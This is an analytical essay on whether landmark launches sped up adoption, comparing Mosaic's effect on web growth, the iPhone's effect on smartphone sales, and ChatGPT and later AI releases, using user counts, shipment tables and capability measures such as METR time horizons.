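The number of computers connected to the internet was rising by about 85 percent a year, according to Paxson. NANOG's *Traffic stats show the transition is really happening!* reports that NSFNET carried 45 billion packets in January 1994, up from 24 billion a year earlier. This growth accounts for the web roughly doubling each year, but not for the web's speed-up in 1993, because the internet had been growing at that rate or faster for years.

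Commercial use became easier in March, when officials reinterpreted the rules that had kept business off the internet. Gray's counts show that this had little effect at first. Addresses ending in ".com" made up 1.5 percent of sites (two sites) in June 1993 and 4.6 percent in December. Without them, the doubling time for the second half of 1993 would still be 2.7 months. By June 1995 they were almost a third of all sites, so businesses contributed much more to the later growth.

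On April 30 CERN's directors declared that anyone could use the web's technology without paying. It is hard to separate the effect of this decision from Mosaic's. The number of servers began to grow faster shortly afterward, so the decision may have contributed, but web traffic on NSFNET had already been doubling monthly. Mosaic also contained CERN's code, and NCSA later licensed the browser to more than a hundred companies, which would have been harder if CERN had charged fees or kept its terms unclear. The free release probably mattered most because it removed a reason not to build on web technology, including Mosaic.

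The University of Minnesota, which had created Gopher, made the opposite choice and announced in February 1993 that it would begin charging licence fees. Gopher was well ahead of the web at the time. A slide from Berners-Lee (1994), in *The rest is history*, summarizes 1992 as "Gopher still preferred", and in the summer of 1993 the Internet Society still reported that companies around the world were rapidly setting up Gopher servers. According to W3C's timeline, the fees drove many volunteers and employees to the web.

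Gopher's traffic shows no exodus after the announcement. In a monthly chart in *WWW packet count info and history* (Sanders, 1994), it grew by about the same amount each month from January 1993 to September 1994. The web passed Gopher in April 1994, more than a year after the announcement. Gopher had become far bigger by then, but the web had grown faster.

However, traffic figures may understate the damage to Gopher. Mosaic could also open Gopher documents, and Berners-Lee pointed out in June 1993 that some Gopher traffic came from people using web browsers, so someone who had abandoned Gopher's own software could still add to its traffic. The fees may also have mattered more to people choosing which kind of server to set up than to readers, and those choices would affect traffic only later. Gopher ran on the same internet as the web and shared much of its audience, so it would be a good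 comparison for estimating Mosaic's effect if neither Mosaic nor the fees had affected it.

### How far ahead Mosaic put the web

The web was already growing before Mosaic. The load on the first server had been rising tenfold a year since 1991, and the number of servers had been rising about fivefold a year since at least the spring of 1992. Growth sped up in 1993, and the server lists give a rough idea of how much.

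If the number of servers had kept doubling every five months after June 1993, the list would have had about 400 servers in June 1994. It actually had over 1,500. The earlier trend would have reached 1,500 around April 1995, about ten months later, so by the formula for discontinuities the web was less than a year ahead of that trend. The number of servers doubled 4.3 times between June 1993 and June 1994, and the earlier trend would have produced 2.4 of those doublings. Mosaic and everything else that was new in 1993 account for the other 1.9, a little under half.

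By December 1994 the web was about 13 months ahead of its old pace, according to Gray's counts, and the lead hardly grew after that. In the first half of 1995 the number of sites doubled in 4.9 months, almost exactly the pace from before mid-1993, so the speed-up had lasted about a year and a half. The true lead may be longer than 13 months, because growth usually slows as a network gets larger, and without Mosaic the web might have fallen below its old pace well before 1995.

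Mosaic probably accounts for most of that lead. Traffic began to climb within weeks of its first test release, and the internet's growth and the early commercial sites cannot explain the change in pace. CERN's decision and Gopher's fees made the web safer to build on, but people still needed a browser they could install. Each new reader gave people more reason to put up a site, so an easier browser could have increased the number of servers without any change in what servers did.

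Without Mosaic, someone else might soon have written a similar browser. ViolaWWW and MidasWWW already had most of its features, and another browser, Cello, appeared in the same year. The missing pieces were pictures on the page, simple installation and people paid to keep improving the program, and none of these required a scientific advance. The absence of Mosaic would probably have delayed the web's growth by a year or so, rather than kept the web inside physics laboratories.

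More than a year after Mosaic's first release, the web was still small. *How popular is the Web?* estimates that it had between 250,000 and 500,000 active users in May 1994. The previous November, the New York Times reporter John Markoff had put the number of internet users at 15 million, in an article that *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet in 1993* quotes. By these estimates, at most about one internet user in thirty was using the web regularly, and perhaps only one in sixty.

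## How quickly did the iPhone change the phone market?

Smartphones, mobile phones that also run programs and browse the web, were selling in the tens of millions before Apple's iPhone went on sale in the United States on June 29, 2007. After the launch, their design changed much sooner than the number of people buying them. Research firms were already estimating shipments every quarter, so the record from before the launch is much better than it is for Mosaic. By those estimates, world shipments grew more slowly in the two years after the launch than in the two years before.

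### Forty years of touch screens

Bill Buxton, a Microsoft researcher who had worked on touch input since the 1980s, began compiling its history because so many people asked about it after Apple announced the iPhone. *Multi-Touch Systems that I Have Known and Loved* (Buxton, 2007) begins with keyboards and early electronic musical instruments. The first touch screen it lists is one that E. A. Johnson of Britain's Royal Radar Establishment described in 1965 and British air traffic controllers later used.

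The first touch screens the public encountered could sense only one finger at a time. A multi-touch device tracks several at once, so someone can, for example, enlarge a picture by spreading two fingers. In 1982 Nimish Mehta of the University of Toronto built the earliest multi-touch system for operating a computer that Buxton knows of. A camera behind a frosted glass panel picked up a dark spot wherever a finger pressed. Two years later Bob Boie of Bell Labs laid a transparent grid of electrical sensors over a display, and people could move objects on the screen with their fingers.

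Touch screens reached phones in the 1990s. IBM and the phone company BellSouth made the Simon, which went on sale in 1994, though Buxton dates it to 1992. He calls it arguably the first smartphone. Its buttons were pictures on a screen that could sense only one touch at a time. In 2004 the Swedish firm Neonode shipped a phone that people operated partly by swiping a finger. Apple got much of its expertise in touch technology from FingerWorks, a small company it bought in early 2005. Two University of Delaware researchers, John Elias and Wayne Westerman, had founded FingerWorks in 1998. The company sold multi-touch pads for computers, including one priced at $179, according to Buxton's *iGesture Pad*.

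Buxton (2008), in *The Long Nose of Innovation*, argues that such a slow start is normal. The essay relies on a 2003 report by Butler Lampson, a colleague at Microsoft, that measured how long technologies such as relational databases took from their first appearance to support a billion-dollar industry. This typically took twenty years, and thirty was not unusual. The computer mouse took thirty, from a prototype in about 1965 to Windows 95. Buxton concludes that any technology that will matter within the next ten years is already at least ten years old, and that most of the creative work goes into refining an idea.

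Multi-touch fits this pattern, since the iPhone came 23 years after Boie's screen. But the wait was 42 years if counted from Johnson's touch screen, and only eight if counted from Westerman's doctoral thesis. Lampson's report covered technologies that had succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others spent twenty years in laboratories without succeeding. The argument is therefore more useful for explaining a success afterwards than for predicting when a technology will catch on.

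### What the first iPhone had and lacked

Most smartphones in 2006 had physical keys. About two thirds of all smartphones ran Symbian, an operating system used mainly by Nokia. Microsoft's Windows Mobile had 14 percent of the market and Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, had 7 percent, according to *64 million smart phones shipped worldwide in 2006* (2007), a release from the market research firm Canalys.

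The iPhone replaced nearly all the keys with a multi-touch screen. Software could draw a keyboard when the owner wanted to type and remove it to make room for a map or a web page. But Buxton points out that a touch screen usually takes both hands and both eyes to operate and can be useless in bright sunlight.

In other ways the iPhone was behind its rivals. It could not use the faster 3G mobile networks, and Apple did not let owners install other companies' programs. By contrast, 46 of the 68 Symbian phone models that came out in 2007 had 3G, and outside developers had written 8,736 programs for Symbian phones by the end of that year, according to Digital-Lifestyles' *Symbian Shift 77.3m Units In 2007*.

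### World sales from 2005 to 2012

The table shows millions of phones per calendar year. Android is Google's operating system, which many manufacturers use.

| Year | All smartphones | Growth on previous year | iPhones | Android phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 44.7 | – | – | – |
| 2006 | 71.6 | 60% | – | – |
| 2007 | 115 | 60% | 3.7 | – |
| 2008 | 143 | 24% | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| 2009 | 166 | 16% | 25.1 | 7.8 |
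| 2010 | 300 | 80% | 47.5 | 69 |
| 2011 | 488 | 63% | 93.1 | 238 |
| 2012 | 713 | 44% | 136 | over 470 |

The totals up to 2011 are Canalys estimates. Those for 2005 and 2006 include wireless handhelds, which Canalys listed separately at the time but counted in its 2007 total, reprinted in PalmInfocenter's *Smartphones Showed Strong Growth in 2007*. The 2012 total and its growth rate come from another research firm, IDC, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Smartphone sales rise 36 percent worldwide*. The iPhone figures for 2007 and 2008 are sums of the quarterly sales in Apple's filings, and the 2010 figure is from IDC's *Smartphone Market Hits All-Time Quarterly High* (2012). The 2012 figure is the sum of first-half sales from Elmer-DeWitt's *How many iPhones did Apple sell last quarter?* (2012), the next quarter's sales from Apple (2012), and IDC's estimate for the last quarter.

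Shipment growth did not speed up when the iPhone came out in 2007. It was 60 percent in both 2006 and 2007, then slowed sharply. At 60 percent a year, shipments would have grown from 115 million phones in 2007 to 488 million in about 3.1 years. They took four, so by 2011 the market was almost a year behind its old trend. Nothing can grow by 60 percent a year for long, so some slowing was likely with or without Apple.

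Researchers disagreed about the size of the slowdown, partly because they defined smartphones differently. Gartner (2009) put growth in 2008 at 13.9 percent and IDC at 22.5 percent. Nokia's figure was 37 percent, according to Directions on Microsoft (2009). ABI's estimates in Computerworld show the fastest growth, at 47 percent. That is slightly faster than IDC's figure of 44 percent for 2006, when the market grew from 56 million phones to 80.5 million, as Fierce Network reported. Even ABI's estimates show no surge, though they could support the argument that growth held steady through the launch.

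The recession that began in late 2008 makes sales in the following years harder to interpret. Gartner thought it had made data plans unaffordable for many people. Shipments of all mobile phones fell 1.6 percent in 2009 and rose 18.5 percent in 2010, according to Semiconductor Today's *Mobile phone market grows 17.9% year-on-year in Q4* (2011). Looking at smartphones' share of all phones removes the part of the slump that affected every kind of phone. Dividing the Canalys figures by IDC's counts of all phones gives a share of about 10 percent in 2007, 12 percent in 2008, 14 percent in 2009 and 22 percent in 2010. The share rose by two points a year through 2009 and then by more than seven in 2010, so economic recovery alone doesn't explain the 2010 jump.

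Other firms also recorded the jump. IDC's *Android Rises, Symbian^3 and Windows Phone 7 Launch* reports growth of 74 percent in 2010, and Strategy Analytics' figures in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments grow 75% to record 94 million in Q4* (2011) imply 67 percent. This looks more like a return to the pace of 2006 and 2007 than a trend break, since 2008 and 2009 were bad years and make a poor baseline. Growth then fell in each of the next three years.

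### North America in late 2007

World totals could hide an effect in the few countries where Apple sold the iPhone. In the last quarter of 2007, smartphone shipments in North America rose 222 percent from a year earlier. They rose 79 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where the iPhone had just gone on sale in three countries, and 23 percent in Asia and the Pacific, where it was not yet available.

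Although this is the order one would expect if the iPhone were driving growth, the North American boom probably owed more to a market that had started late and was catching up than to one new phone. The iPhone made up only 27 percent of North American shipments that quarter, and without it shipments would still have risen by about 135 percent. RIM sold more phones there than Apple did, and RIM's worldwide growth had begun earlier, helped by the Pearl, a BlackBerry for ordinary consumers that was already selling well in late 2006. Publicity for the iPhone may also have helped sell some BlackBerrys.

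The boom lasted through 2008. IDC's figures for that year show growth of 70 percent in North America, about three times the world rate (Ziegler, 2009, *Phone shipments plunge 12.6 percent year over year in Q4 '08*).

### The price cut, the 3G model and Android

Apple's quarterly sales make it possible to compare the launch with the changes that followed it.

| Quarter | iPhones sold (millions) | What changed |
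|---|---|---|
| April–June 2007 | 0.27 | US launch, two days before the quarter ended |
| July–September 2007 | 1.12 | Price cut from $599 to $399 in September |
| October–December 2007 | 2.32 | First European sales; holiday shopping |
| January–March 2008 | 1.70 | |
| April–June 2008 | 0.72 | |
| July–September 2008 | 6.89 | iPhone 3G, App Store, carrier subsidies |
| October–December 2008 | 4.36 | First Android phone on sale |
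| January–March 2009 | 3.79 | |
| April–June 2009 | 5.21 | |
| July–September 2009 | 7.37 | |

iPhone sales doubled in the quarter after the price cut, but that quarter also included the holidays and the European launches. By the following spring, Apple was selling fewer iPhones than in the phone's first full quarter.

The largest jump came in July 2008. Apple (2008) reported selling 6.9 million iPhones that quarter, more than in the previous five quarters combined. This comparison exaggerates the change. Gartner found that more than 2 million of those phones were still unsold in shops and warehouses at the end of the quarter, as Fortune (2008) reported, and counted 4.7 million sales to users. The quarter before had also been unusually weak, perhaps because people were waiting for the new model, as Elmer-DeWitt reported they did in 2012. Comparing the same six months a year apart is fairer.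 Apple sold 4.0 million iPhones from October 2007 to March 2008 and 8.2 million from October 2008 to March 2009, during a recession.

No one can say which of the changes made in July 2008 caused this doubling. The new model could use 3G networks. The App Store let owners install third-party programs. AT&T, Apple's American carrier, began subsidising the phone, which cut the upfront price to $199. Apple also signed agreements with carriers in more than 70 countries, having sold the first model in only a handful. This expansion alone could account for much of the increase, since most of the world's phone buyers had been unable to buy an iPhone before.

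Despite these changes, growth in the world market slowed in 2008 and again in 2009. The market's growth matched the rise of Android more closely than that of the iPhone. Yearly smartphone shipments rose by 322 million between 2009 and 2011, with Android phones accounting for 230 million of the increase and iPhones for 68 million. In the last quarter of 2010, Android passed Symbian to become the most popular phone operating system, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Android now world's most popular phone OS*.

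Price seems to have been the main reason. Manufacturers could use Android without paying for it, and many competed to make cheaper phones with it. Weintraub (2011) reported Canalys' view that this had brought smartphones to the mass market. IDC also credited falling phone prices, better features and cheaper data plans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011). Android did not account for all of the growth in 2010, since shipments of smartphones that ran neither Google's nor Apple's software also rose by about 37 percent that year, before falling by about 14 percent in 2011. Cheaper data and a stronger economy were evidently helping the older systems too, until buyers moved away from them.

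### How soon rivals changed their phones

Other manufacturers reacted to the iPhone long before the market grew. In its review of 2007, Canalys wrote that the iPhone's interface had prompted "a lot of design activity among competitors" and that it expected much more in 2008. By the end of 2008, RIM was selling the touch-screen BlackBerry Storm and HTC had made the first Android phone, the T-Mobile G1. Comms Business listed both among the products that drove sales in the fourth quarter. Strong sales of two touch-screen phones helped Samsung enter the top five smartphone makers for the first time, according to CRN's *Smartphone Sales Slowed In Q4; Nokia, RIM Hold Lead*. Nokia's share of the smartphone market fell from 50.9 to 40.8 percent in a year.

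What people bought changed just as fast. Figures in Canalys' *Majority of smart phones now have touch screens* (2010) show that touch-screen models made up a quarter of smartphone shipments in 2008 and 55 percent in the last quarter of 2009. Nokia's shipments of touch-screen smartphones rose from half a million to 22 million in a single year. Even without Apple's phones, the touch-screen share doubled, from about 17 percent in 2008 to 36 percent in 2009. These were the two slowest years for the market as a whole.

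Not all of this was imitation. Phones had included touch screens since the Simon, and HTC shipped more than 7 million touch-screen phones in 2008. Buxton warns that "touch screen" covers so many kinds of interaction that the term means very little, and the Canalys count does not separate multi-touch screens from those that sense a single finger or a stylus. But touch screens had not become dominant in the years before the iPhone, and Nokia's sudden change of direction is hard to explain without it.

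### Was 2007 the turning point?

The best argument for dating the change to 2007 is that the phones that accounted for the later growth resembled the iPhone much more than they resembled the smartphones of 2006. In early 2008, Canalys described Android as an idea that had yet to become a viable product. By the time Android became widespread, Apple had shown what such a phone could look like and how outside developers could sell programs for it. On this view, the manufacturers of cheap phones spread a design that Apple had made popular, and the delay was the time they needed to copy it and bring down the cost.

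The argument against 2007 as the turning point rests on who bought smartphones and when. Falling prices were already driving growth in 2006, when IDC noted that some models cost less than $200. Apple's annual market share never rose much above a fifth up to 2012. Steve Jobs said in October 2008 that Apple did not want to leave a "price umbrella", meaning prices high enough for competitors to undercut, according to AppleInsider's *Notes of interest for Apple's Q4 2008 conference call*. Yet a few years later Canalys observed that the market's momentum was coming from cheap phones, which Apple did not sell.

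The two arguments conflict only over whether cheap smartphones would have sold as well with the old designs. Some evidence suggests they would not have. In a Canalys survey of 4,000 consumers in late 2009, 60 percent wanted a touch screen on their next phone, and the older systems lost customers in 2011 even as the market grew by 63 percent. But Android phones also had more programs and more manufacturers by then, so the touch screen does not fully explain the shift. Another company might also have made a phone like the iPhone within a few years, since Neonode was already selling a phone operated by swiping and multi-touch was more than twenty years old.

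The change in phone design can reasonably be dated to 2007, but most buyers kept choosing simpler phones for several years. Smartphones first outsold them over a full year in 2013, with 53.6 percent of sales, according to Gartner (2014).

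## Did ChatGPT and later AI releases follow the same pattern?

ChatGPT's release was more like Mosaic's than the iPhone's. OpenAI made a technology that programmers had been using for more than two years free and easy to try, and the number of users shot up within days. Several later surprises in AI had other causes. Investors panicked in January 2025 over a Chinese company whose low costs had been public for a month. In October 2026, OpenAI chose to release hundreds of mathematical results on a single day. AI's capabilities did begin to improve faster, but about two years after ChatGPT's release, with models that few ChatGPT users chose at first.

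### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In June 2020, OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, a language model trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. It could write passable essays and short programs, but OpenAI had trained it to continue a text rather than to answer a request. Someone who typed a question might get more questions back, as if the model were completing an exam paper. To get an answer, people usually wrote out several questions with their answers, added their own question at the end and let the model continue.

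Until November 2021, people who wanted to use GPT-3 also had to join a waiting list. OpenAI offered the model through an API, which lets one program send text to another and receive a reply. Nine months after launching the API, the company counted tens of thousands of developers and more than 300 applications using it.

In January 2022 OpenAI replaced its default language models with versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. To make them, it had paid people to write good answers to sample requests and to rank several of the model's answers to the same request. It then trained a second model to predict those rankings and adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that evaluators preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters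 (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

ChatGPT used a model from the next series, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI tuned the model further on conversations in which trainers had written both sides, so people could ask follow-up questions or tell it to try again. The company released ChatGPT on a free website on November 30.

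ChatGPT added little raw capability. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, that OpenAI staff thought of it as a "research preview" of a two-year-old technology. "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," the scientist Liam Fedus said. Jan Leike, who worked on the tuning, said that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year, and that standard tests showed no great difference between them and ChatGPT. Nobody at the company had prepared for a hit. John Schulman, a co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, had expected it to gain a following but not become a mainstream product.

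### Similar systems that few people used

Meta, the owner of Facebook, released two free language models to the public in the four months before ChatGPT. The table compares them with GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

| System | Public release | Who could use it | How people used it | Early response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API | June 2020 | Waiting list until November 2021, then paid use after a free trial | Text box or their own software | Tens of thousands of developers after nine months |
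| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | Free, United States only | Chat | About 70,000 conversations in the first few days |
| Galactica | November 15, 2022 | Free | Text box for scientific topics | Meta withdrew it after three days |
| ChatGPT | November 30, 2022 | Free in most countries | Chat | A million users within a week |

BlenderBot 3 shows that a free chat page was not enough to popularize the technology. It was about as large as GPT-3 and could search the internet, but it often lost track of the conversation and sometimes repeated conspiracy theories. Galactica, which Meta had trained on scientific papers, wrote convincing articles with invented references, and scientists immediately attacked it. ChatGPT also made things up, but OpenAI had promised less, and a person asking for a poem or a recipe could tolerate mistakes that a scientist could not.

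The API shows that a good model was not enough either. After November 2021, anyone in a supported country could register and type requests to nearly the same model on a web page called the Playground. Few people outside the software industry did. They would have had to know it existed, learn how to phrase a request, and pay once the trial credit ran out. ChatGPT was the first of the four to combine useful answers with a page that anyone could use. Four cases are too few to tell how much each factor mattered.

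Before ChatGPT brought language models to the general public, GitHub Copilot had begun to bring them to programmers by building them into a convenient product. Copilot, which suggests lines of code as a programmer types, ran on a descendant of GPT-3, and more than 1.2 million developers tried it in the year before its full release in June 2022.

### How many people used ChatGPT

ZDNET's *ChatGPT just became the fastest-growing 'app' of all time* reports that ChatGPT reached a million users in its first week. The more famous figure, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, is an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS. It was based on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, rather than on OpenAI's records. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reports that the data showed an average of about 13 million different visitors a day in January, more than twice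 December's level. If both numbers are right, the average user visited on about four days that month. UBS compared ChatGPT's growth with that of TikTok, which took nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram, which took about two and a half years, Fortune (2023) reported.

OpenAI began publishing its own counts later, and it counts people who use ChatGPT in a given week. The figures below are the company's.

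| Date | Weekly users | Doubling time since previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | – |
| August 2024 | 200 million | about 10 months |
| February 2025 | 400 million | about 6 months |
| October 2025 | 800 million | about 7.5 months |
| February 2026 | 900 million | over 2 years |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 17 months |

ChatGPT's growth slowed abruptly after the first two months, and visits to its website fell by about a tenth between May and June 2023. Growth sped up again in late 2024, by which time OpenAI had given free users a much better model. In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator, and cartoon portraits made with it spread widely on social media.

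The widely repeated figure of about 800 million users in April 2025 is probably too high. Fortune (2025) published it after Altman said that "something like 10% of the world" used OpenAI's systems a lot and an interviewer mentioned that the user base had doubled in weeks. OpenAI did not report 800 million weekly users until October.

OpenAI had expected to reach a billion users early in 2026 but faced stronger competition, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). ChatGPT passed that mark in August, about 44 months after its launch, as The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* calculated. TikTok took 49 months and Facebook 103 to reach a billion monthly users, which is easier than reaching a billion weekly users. In early December 2026, ChatGPT still had about 1.2 billion users. Roughly one user in twelve was paying,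 according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

Meta AI, an assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, less than half the time ChatGPT took. A company that already has billions of customers can evidently gain a large number of users without a famous launch, though that number doesn't measure how much they use the assistant. Google announced 900 million monthly users for its Gemini assistant in May 2026, but the research firm Sensor Tower, which applies the same method to every app, estimated 662 million for Gemini and 1.1 billion for ChatGPT.

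No single series of user numbers covers the periods before and after ChatGPT's launch, so the size of the jump can only be guessed roughly. If Copilot's 1.2 million users in mid-2022 were the whole audience for such products, and that audience had been doubling every five months, as the number of web servers did before Mosaic took off, reaching 100 million at that rate would have taken about 32 months. It took seven, so ChatGPT was about two years ahead of that trend. The lead could be several times larger if the earlier growth was slower.

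ChatGPT fits the pattern well by the tests applied to the other launches. Use rose within days of the release and had not fallen back four years later. The only other obvious cause is that free image generators such as Stable Diffusion had made people curious about AI in the summer of 2022. That curiosity may have helped ChatGPT find an audience, but it did not do the same for BlenderBot 3, released in August, or Galactica, released in November.

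### DeepSeek and the share-price fall of January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like the "thinking" models in ChatGPT. Anyone could download it. One week later, DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's American App Store, and shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips if good models could be built cheaply.

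Little of this was new on the day of the fall, but many more people had learned of DeepSeek over the last weekend of January. R1 had been out for a week, and OpenAI had shown a reasoning model, o1, the previous September. The figure that alarmed people most, about $5.6 million for the computing in one training run, came from DeepSeek's late-December paper on an earlier model, V3. That figure excluded salaries, hardware purchases and all the experiments before the final run.

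R1's low price was less of a break with the past than the reaction suggests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $60 for o1, a 27-fold difference. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 27-fold drop takes about 15 months. R1 came out four months after o1's first release, so it was about 11 months ahead of the trend. That probably overstates its lead, because list prices include profit. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released a small reasoning model at only twice R1's price.

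Nvidia's shares reached a new record by June, so the investors who sold in January had misjudged how, or at least how soon, cheaper models would affect demand for chips. The pressure on AI prices lasted longer than the fall in Nvidia's shares. In July 2026 AFP reported that many businesses were turning to less advanced models, particularly Chinese ones, to control their costs, and that OpenAI had just cut the price of its cheapest new model by 80 percent. R1 drew sudden attention to a fall in costs that had been going on for years and has continued.

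### The spread of coding agents

Coding agents had no single launch comparable to ChatGPT's on November 30, 2022. An agent takes a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and works on it in steps, running the code and reading the results. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its Codex agents in April and May. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $500 million by the end of August, $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion the following February. It therefore doubled in about three months, then grew slightly faster.

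Programmers nevertheless remember a turning point. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents basically hadn't worked until the previous December. The most widely used measure of this ability, the *time horizon*, shows fast growth but no comparable jump. To calculate it, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then runs each AI system on the same tasks. It fits a curve that estimates the system's chance of success based on how long a task takes people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures how difficult a task the system can handle, not how long the system takes, since the system usually works several times faster than a person.

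According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had one of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports predicting in mid-January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and says that by March this already looked much too cautious.

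The step from five hours to 12 equals almost nine months of progress at the old pace, when horizons doubled every seven months. That is about six months more than the time that had passed. At the faster pace of 2025, the lead shrinks to about three months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. A modest jump in what the agents could do, if there was one at all, seems to have felt like a change of kind to people whose daily tasks were just beyond what earlier models could do.

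Claude's chat app shows how little a launch date can matter. It came out in July 2023, and its mobile version grew from an estimated 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, according to Similarweb figures reported by The News in Data. Its user count therefore doubled about every three months in the app's third year.

### The mathematics release of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check line by line.

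Anyone who had followed mathematics tests had seen a steep rise beforehand. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems run by Epoch AI, and its Tier 4 contains the hardest, at the level of research. The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time, scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

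Even this rise does not require a sudden change in ability. A score is the share of problems solved, so it cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent, and it moves fastest in the middle. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard formula from educational testing for the chance that a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

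Here a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. When a model's ability equals the problem's difficulty, its chance of solving the problem is one half. Suppose all the Tier 4 problems were equally hard and ability rose by the same amount every month. At intervals of three and a half months, the score would go from 5 percent to 22, 59, 89 and 98. It would rise 37 points in the second interval alone, even though ability was still growing at the same rate. Real test problems differ in difficulty, which would spread the rise out somewhat.

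The October release was sudden partly because of how OpenAI published it. AI systems had been solving occasional open problems since the previous winter, including some of the many left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and each result appeared when someone found it. OpenAI instead gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and held the answers for a joint release. Because OpenAI chose the date, we can't tell from it when the model became able to solve the problems, or whether a slightly weaker model could have solved half of them in the spring.

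OpenAI released further major proofs in the following weeks, which suggests that October was more than a one-off. But measuring whether mathematics has permanently sped up would require a monthly count of solved problems, with the same kinds of problem before and after.

### The backlog effect

The way the release was organised explains only part of the burst. The rest comes from the *backlog effect*, in which many old problems are solved at about the same time once a model passes the level at which people had got stuck. Mathematicians had been collecting unsolved problems for more than a century, so there was already a backlog when a good enough model arrived.

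A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. A list ranks open problems by difficulty, starting just above the level of the best experts because people have already solved everything up to that level. The first step of difficulty on the list has 100 problems, the next has 80, then 64, then 51. A model starts far below the experts and improves by one step a month.

| Month | Model's level | Old problems newly solved |
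|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three steps below the best experts | 0 |
| 2 | Two steps below | 0 |
| 3 | One step below | 0 |
| 4 | Equal to the best experts | 0 |
| 5 | One step above | 100 |
| 6 | Two steps above | 80 |
| 7 | Three steps above | 64 |
| 8 | Four steps above | 51 |

The model improves by the same amount each month, but it makes no discoveries in the first four months and 100 in the fifth. A list of unsolved problems doesn't show progress from novice to near-expert, because human experts have already solved the problems that would have shown it. If the model's owner first tries it on the list in month 8, it produces 295 solutions in one day. After that, fewer problems it can solve remain, unless the model keeps improving or people pose new problems as fast as it solves the old ones.

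Real problems are less orderly. A problem may be open because it is hard, or because nobody competent has spent a week on it. A model weaker than the best experts can solve problems of the second kind because it can keep working on them. OpenAI's results probably include both kinds. The 372 problems are only about 9 percent of those the model tried, which leaves room for more bursts as models improve.

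Historical ciphers are a second example. In the autumn of 2026, people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of coded messages that codebreakers had failed to solve for decades or centuries, according to AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that most of the list had been solved since mid-September.

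No company coordinated these solutions, so the burst cannot be the result of a joint release. Better models could explain it, but so could attention. More people tried once news of the first successes spread, and a model from the year before may have been able to solve some of the ciphers. As with aeroplane patents after 1906, a visible success may have drawn in people who could have started earlier. Giving the same ciphers to older models would separate the two causes, since the older models would fail if the burst came from capability and succeed if it came from attention.

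### What the broad measures show

Single releases are poor evidence about the pace of AI as a whole, so measures that cover many models over several years are more useful. Of these, METR's time horizons go back the furthest. They followed a smooth trend from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months, according to METR (2026). The trend did not visibly change when ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period.

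The trend has since steepened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that horizons had doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025, with no very large jumps. METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best public models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgement.

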